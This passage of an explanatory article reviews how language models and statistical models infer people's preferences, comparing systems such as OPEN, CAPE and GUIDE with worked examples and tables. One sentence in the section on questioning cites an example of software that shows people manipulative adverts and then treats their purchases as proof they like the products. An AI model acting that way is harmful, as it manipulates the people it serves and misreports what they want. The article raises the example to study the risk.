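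A developer could also ask people to compare both outcomes and decisions. A program could then learn that winning a lottery is better than losing, but that buying a ticket is usually a mistake. It needs both facts to infer what the person wants.

### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. The two can conflict even on a mundane subject. In the GATE study, one participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues suggest that people may not fully understand their own preferences, especially on technical matters. The participant probably hadn't thought of universities when writing the rule, so the later choice seems a better guide to what they wanted.

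In other cases, what people say may be a better guide to what they want than what they do. Suppose a reader says she wants fewer celebrity stories but opens one every night. Inferring her preferences from her clicks assumes that she clicks rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumption as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean a person wanted to fail.

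Choices can also contradict one another. Shah and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but some take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. An observer has to decide which choice reflects what they want. Attempts to avoid temptation are useful evidence. In the experiments, one type of simulated person predicted that a small reward would tempt it and took a longer, riskier route to avoid it. Similarly, if the reader hides the celebrity section, we have more reason to believe what she says, although we are still assuming that her plans deserve more weight than her impulses.

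Accuracy tests usually treat one side of such a conflict as correct. The GATE study scored predictions against people's verdicts on test items, so a model that followed the participant's written rule would lose marks for rejecting the .edu address. That seems fair for email addresses. But a newspaper that scores predictions against clicks will penalize a program that follows the reader's wish for fewer celebrity stories.

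### Does questioning change what people want?

A system can also influence the preferences it is meant to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of software that shows people manipulative adverts, then infers from their purchases that they like the products. A questioner might have a milder effect by drawing attention to some considerations and not others.

Li and colleagues found no such effect, but they compared only the share of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the share who said yes after writing a description. Suppose GPT-4's questions led 6 people in a group of 30 to change from yes to no, and another 6 from no to yes. The share would stay the same although 12 people had changed their minds. Writing a description might also change people's views, so both groups could have shifted.

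The experiments on question wording show that a small change can affect people's answers, but they don't show whether it affects what people want. To find out, researchers could ask the same people to judge the same items before the questioning, immediately afterwards and some weeks later. They would also need a comparison group that nobody questioned in between, because people sometimes change their answers without prompting.

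## What is gained by combining the methods?

A weighted sum can only capture preferences about the features on its list, but a language model can write a plausible list for almost any subject. The language model may misjudge how much one feature matters compared with another, which a weighted sum handles with simple arithmetic. Some researchers therefore use a language model to propose the features and word the questions, and a small statistical model to keep the weights and choose what to ask about. Compositional preference models divide the work in a similar way, but people chose their features and the program never asked anyone a question.

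*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) supports keeping the weights outside the language model. It reports that the language model often reasoned well but could be less accurate when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs. Accuracy rose above 80% in a pilot with a stronger OpenAI model, so this weakness may matter less with newer models.

### How OPEN works

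Handa and colleagues built a system called OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language) and tested it on news articles. Before the reader has said anything, GPT-4 uses a general description of the task to write ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them from most to least important.

The program turns this ranking into a prior. Each weight starts as a bell curve centred on 0, and the curves get narrower in equal steps from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The prior therefore allows for stronger feelings about the features that GPT-4 ranks higher, but treats the reader as equally likely to like or dislike a feature such as science.

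To choose a question, the program considers pairs of imaginary articles that each have two of the ten features, such as science and cooking. There are 45 such articles and 990 ways to pair them, few enough for the program to calculate the expected information gain of every pair and pick the best. In preliminary tests, ten features with two per article gave the best balance between making questions informative and not tiring the reader. GPT-4 then puts the chosen pair into plain English and adds invented examples, and the reader picks option A or option B.

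OPEN tracks the posterior with a particle filter, the population of personas described earlier. After an answer, every persona gets a share of the total in proportion to the probability it gave to that answer. Here are four personas with only two weights each, as a reader picks science over politics three times:

| Weights (science, politics) | Probability of picking science | Share at the start | After one answer | After three |
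|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0, 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| −1, 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

After three answers, two of the four personas hold 98% of the total. If this went on, one persona would hold nearly all of it, and the program would treat that persona's weights as certain even if they were only the best of a poor selection.

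OPEN avoids this by replacing the population after every answer. It fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas and draws new ones from it. In the example, the average weight for science after one answer is 1.29, with a standard deviation of 0.79, so the new personas might have science weights of 0.9 or 1.6, which none of the original four had. But a bell curve has only one peak, so if a reader's answers fitted two very different sets of weights, many of the new personas would fall in between and match neither set.

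To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 reads the headline and introduction of each article and assigns the article a value for every feature. The program calculates the Bradley-Terry probability for each persona, averages these probabilities and predicts the more probable choice. Applying the weights takes very little computation.

### Which part of OPEN helped?

Handa and colleagues recruited 39 to 48 people for each version of the system. After the five minutes of questions described earlier, participants chose one article from each of 15 pairs. The articles covered subjects from weekly recipes to the fighting in Myanmar. As in the GATE study, the score weighted earlier gains in accuracy more heavily.

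The full OPEN system scored highest. The score was lower when GPT-4 made the predictions from answers to OPEN's questions, so the explicit weights led to better predictions from the same kind of evidence. The score was also lower when GPT-4 chose the pairs and the statistical model made the predictions, which suggests that calculating the information gain helped.

In another version, participants saw the pairs as raw lists of features that they had to interpret themselves, and predictions became much worse. The researchers describe this as the purely statistical approach, but GPT-4 had still supplied the features and scored the articles. The result shows the value of clear wording, but not how OPEN would compare with a statistical model whose features an editor had chosen.

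The best kind of question depends on what will process the answer. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, whether GPT-4 or the program had chosen the pairs. But OPEN's statistical model can't use open-ended answers, and the combination of pairwise questions and explicit weights still scored higher overall.

The researchers also asked participants to rank the features by importance. They turned each ranking into weights, using either equal steps or steps that shrank exponentially, and used these weights to predict the same choices. They did worse than the weights OPEN had learned. OPEN's own weights also did worse when the researchers kept only their order, so their sizes were evidently useful. Suppose a reader's weights are 3 for science, 0.5 for food and 0.4 for politics. A ranking with equal steps might turn these into 3, 2 and 1. An article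 about both food and politics would then get the same score as a science article, though their true rewards are 0.9 and 3.

Participants described similar problems. One who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained that it ignored much of the input "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Another said it kept asking the same question in the same way. Someone who answered GPT-4's pairwise questions thought it should have compared their earlier choices with one another. A participant who saw the raw features was "thoroughly confused". People found the versions about equally demanding, so OPEN's better questions didn't take noticeably more effort.

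People's impressions were a poor guide to how much a system had learned. Before the test, participants felt that GPT-4's pairwise questions had covered their preferences well. Their ratings dropped sharply after they saw the test articles, and predictions based on their answers were no more accurate than those from other methods.

The study covers one subject area and one language model. With about 40 people per version, small differences could be due to chance. OPEN fixes its ten features at the start, so it can't learn about anything GPT-4 left off the list.

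### What other people's preferences add

Other people's preferences can help a system learn what a new user wants. If most people who want detailed explanations also want worked examples, her answer about detail is evidence about both. Bose and colleagues built CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation) to use such patterns in a "cold start", when the system has no earlier data about the user.

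The simulated users came from *PrefDisco* and want problems explained in different ways. For each problem, the program considers 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. The program asks about five, and the user rates each from 1 to 5 or says that she has no strong preference. If a user cares about three criteria, a program that picked its five at random would find only one of them on average.

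CAPE fills in the rest by linear regression, predicting each criterion from the other 14. For each of those 14, the inputs are whether the user has answered and what she said. With a constant, that makes 29 parameters per criterion and about 12,000 altogether. In one example, two users are asked about conversational tone. CAPE next asks the user who gives it a 5 about humour, and the user who gives it a 1 about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three of each user's preferences.

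Here the language model has a smaller role than in OPEN. The questions are fixed ratings that need no rewording, and GPT-4.1 only writes the final explanation from the predicted preferences. These are the results on the same scale as for *PrefDisco*, from 0 (no information about the user) to 100 (full information):

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
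| Prompted language model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Questioner trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

In the third row, assuming that every user has average preferences achieves 75.5% of the possible improvement without asking anything. CAPE's five questions add another 5.3 points, about a fifth of what remained. Most of the large gap between CAPE and the prompted model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, is therefore not due to better questions. The prompted model had no data about the population, and a fairer test would have given it the average preferences to start from.

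The choice of questions mattered even less. When CAPE asked questions at random but used the same regressions to interpret the answers, the explanations scored only 0.01 lower on a five-point scale than with the best selection method. Five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap left by the population average, while five random ones closed 21%. A sixth random question made up the difference. But when the researchers removed the correlations between criteria, so that the program could not infer anything about formality from an answer about humour, the results stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked.

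The questioner trained by reinforcement learning had access to the same preference data, yet in three of the four subjects it did worse than asking no questions. Its training gave it only one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which of the five questions had been useful. It settled on a nearly fixed list of questions. For one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same three opening questions. In mathematics, it never changed its next question when given a different answer, whereas CAPE did so in 39 to 62% of cases, depending on the subject.

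Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on problems it hadn't seen in training, but the simulated users may not have been new. CAPE's results may therefore partly reflect what it had learned about those users' habits.

### More kinds of question, and rules that people can edit

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, describe a system of the same name (Generative Utility Inference and Decision Engine) that extends OPEN. They tested it on recommending investment portfolios. It uses a weighted sum and a particle filter too, but it can ask an investor to do any of the following:

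- choose between two portfolios
- say which of two things matters more, such as low fees or steady income
- say whether a limit, such as "nothing above 40% risk", is firm or only a tendency
- explain in her own words what she wants.

As with the feature questions in the driving experiments, each kind of answer can update the same posterior if the program can work out the answer's probability. For free text, a language model rates how strongly the remark supports or opposes each preference on the list, and the program converts the ratings into a limited adjustment to the posterior. For example, "I love volatility" shifts it towards a high tolerance for risk. The adjustment is approximate because nobody knows the true probability that an investor with given weights would use those words.

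GUIDE also tries to avoid OPEN's problem with missing features. In a discovery phase, the language model proposes new preferences based on what the investor has said. The program accepts a proposal only if it corresponds to measured properties of the portfolios, adds something the list doesn't already cover, and doesn't combine conflicting properties. The program then switches to refining the weights, but keeps looking for missing preferences in the background.

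To choose a type of question, the program calculates how much each type should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. Some types reduce it less than expected, so the program multiplies each type's expected gain by a running score of its past success. The score starts at 1, falls to 0.5 if a question of that type fails to reduce uncertainty, and falls to 0.25 after a second failure. A success then raises it to 0.625. The language model words only the chosen question, which keeps costs down.

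GUIDE replaces its personas only when the effective sample size drops below half the population, whereas OPEN replaces them after every answer. The effective sample size is usually calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the example with four personas, it falls from 4 to 2.6 after one answer, 2.1 after two and 1.8 after three. To replace the personas, the program copies the more probable ones and shifts their weights slightly, keeping or rejecting each shift based on how well it fits all the answers so far.

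Rules can express preferences that a weighted sum can't. A firm rule removes every portfolio that breaks it, while a soft rule lowers the probability of weights that conflict with it. If an investor's choices keep breaking a firm rule, the program downgrades it.

Other rules come from a survey of American investors. For example, the program may find that people aged 55 and over score 12 points below average on how far ahead they plan, and that 80% of them are below average. It turns this into a rule with a confidence of 0.8, which shifts the starting weights for an older investor. Before the rule is used, a developer reads it as an English sentence and can accept or delete it, or change its threshold, confidence and strength. This makes the assumptions behind the starting weights easier to inspect than GPT-4's ranking in OPEN. The study didn't measure whether such edits improve the recommendations.

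### How much GUIDE's parts contribute

Tiwari and colleagues created five simulated investors, including an aggressive young one and a conservative retiree, and ran 50 conversations of 15 turns with each. After every turn, each system recommended one of 75 portfolios based on data from Fidelity and Vanguard. The researchers then calculated the recommendation regret, which is the true reward of the best available portfolio minus that of the one recommended. These are the averages, where 0 is a perfect recommendation:

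| Turn | OPEN | GUIDE, choices between pairs only | With survey priors | With priors and discovery | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.442 | 0.444 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.269 | 0.281 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE's regret at turn 5 was more than 90% below OPEN's. The survey priors made no visible difference by themselves, and most of the improvement among GUIDE's own versions came when the researchers added discovery. They didn't test discovery without the priors, so the two may help each other. Adding the other kinds of question made little difference up to turn 5 and made results worse later. By turn 15, the full system was slightly worse than the simplest version.

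The researchers blame the rebound on late questions of a different type, which disturb weights that already fit well. GUIDE would normally stop asking once its ranking had settled, but the researchers ran every system for 15 turns to compare them. A well-timed automatic stop would avoid some of the rebound.

The comparison with OPEN is less fair than it looks. OPEN had to use ten broad yes-or-no features that GPT-5.4-mini invented, while GUIDE had measured properties such as volatility and fees and used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Even the simplest version of GUIDE was well ahead of OPEN after one turn. The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 question the investors without a statistical model. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than these models for two of the five investors, but the researchers describe it only as competitive for the other three. A strong language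 model alone is therefore harder to beat than OPEN, and comparing GUIDE with one is the better test of whether combining the methods is worthwhile.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Because researchers know a simulated user's true rewards, they can calculate exactly how far a recommendation falls short, which nobody can do for a real investor. Simulations also make it easy to run the same conversation 50 times with one component missing.

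However, a simulated user has to want something in some particular form, and the choice can favour one method. Each of GUIDE's investors had a true reward that was a weighted sum of portfolio properties, the same form that GUIDE fits. Real investors may not be like that. Suppose one wants the highest return but strongly dislikes any risk above 0.5, so that her true reward is the return minus 5 times the excess risk:

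| Portfolio | Return | Risk | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

No weights on return and risk put the moderate portfolio first, because each step down the table adds the same amounts of return and risk. If a step raises the inferred reward, the program recommends the bold portfolio, with a regret of 1.2. If a step lowers it, the program recommends the cautious one, with a regret of 0.2. More questions about the weights won't help. But if the program asks about limits and learns that 0.5 is the most risk she will accept, it can rule out the bold portfolio and recommend the moderate one. A weighted sum has no sharp limits to discover, so GUIDE's test may overstate how well the weighted sum would work for real people and understate the value of questions about rules.

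CAPE's users raise a different concern, because language models wrote their preferences. If the models gave nearly everyone who likes detail a taste for worked examples, CAPE would learn this pattern and do well in the test, even if real people's tastes were less predictable. The users also said so when they didn't care about something, such as storytelling, whereas a real person might pick a number to be helpful and mislead the program. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be noisy, inconsistent or still changing their minds, and say they didn't test for this.

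How a simulated user talks also matters. As described earlier, a cooperative one accepted a questioner's false claims about what it had said. The topic matters too, because simulated users in the GATE study were a good guide to real people except on a moral question.

### Evidence from real choices

A combined system can also use the language model's knowledge to set the starting weights. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested this on real people's recorded choices. They describe a person to a language model, such as a Swiss commuter in her forties with a middle income, and ask how many francs she would pay to save an hour. They ask for an amount of money because a weight has no natural unit. If the answer is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so the program sets the weight of a minute to half the weight of a franc. It centres a prior on the resulting weights and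 updates it by Bayes' rule as her choices come in.

The researchers used seven datasets, six from surveys with hypothetical choices and one from real trips in London, and tested 100 people from each. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly before the program had seen any of the person's own:

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model predicts directly | Language model sets the prior | Prior from other people's choices |
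|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| New cars, United States | 33.6 | 47.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 56.1 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

Predictions were up to 18 points more accurate when the language model set the prior than when it predicted the choices directly, and never significantly less accurate. Direct prediction fell further behind on four of the datasets as the program revealed more of each person's choices. This supports OPEN's finding that explicit weights make better use of answers. But the language model was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

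As with CAPE, data about other people helped more. The last column, which uses data from everyone outside the test group, has the highest value in every row. Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a survey would need to match the language model's prior. Based on the probabilities given to people's actual choices, it would need about 6 to 40, depending on the dataset. Based on accuracy, it would need about 6 at most, except for beer, where it would need about 65. On most datasets, the prior helped almost as much when the language model had no information about the individual, so most of its value came from what the model had learned about how people in general choose.

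The language model was also badly overconfident. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range for each amount, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the program could learn from a person's choices as quickly as it did with a standard spread. They therefore took only the centre of the prior from the language model and set the spread themselves. Much of the prior's benefit soon disappeared as the program observed a user's own choices. On three of the datasets, a single choice eliminated the accuracy advantage of the language model's prior over the uninformed one.

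The experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, with about 900 people, test another part of the combination, the language model's choice of features. Its ten named dimensions had predicted choices better than ten random ones. Because random dimensions are easy to beat, the researchers also compared the named dimensions with the first ten principal components, the directions along which the descriptions of the options vary most. The named dimensions captured only about half as much of this variation, but they predicted choices better for moral dilemmas and about equally well for films. The language model had evidently found differences that matter to people, not just the most noticeable ones.

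The pairs in these experiments didn't depend on earlier answers. The researchers propose choosing pairs by information gain as a next step. Tiwari and colleagues likewise leave testing GUIDE with real people to future work.
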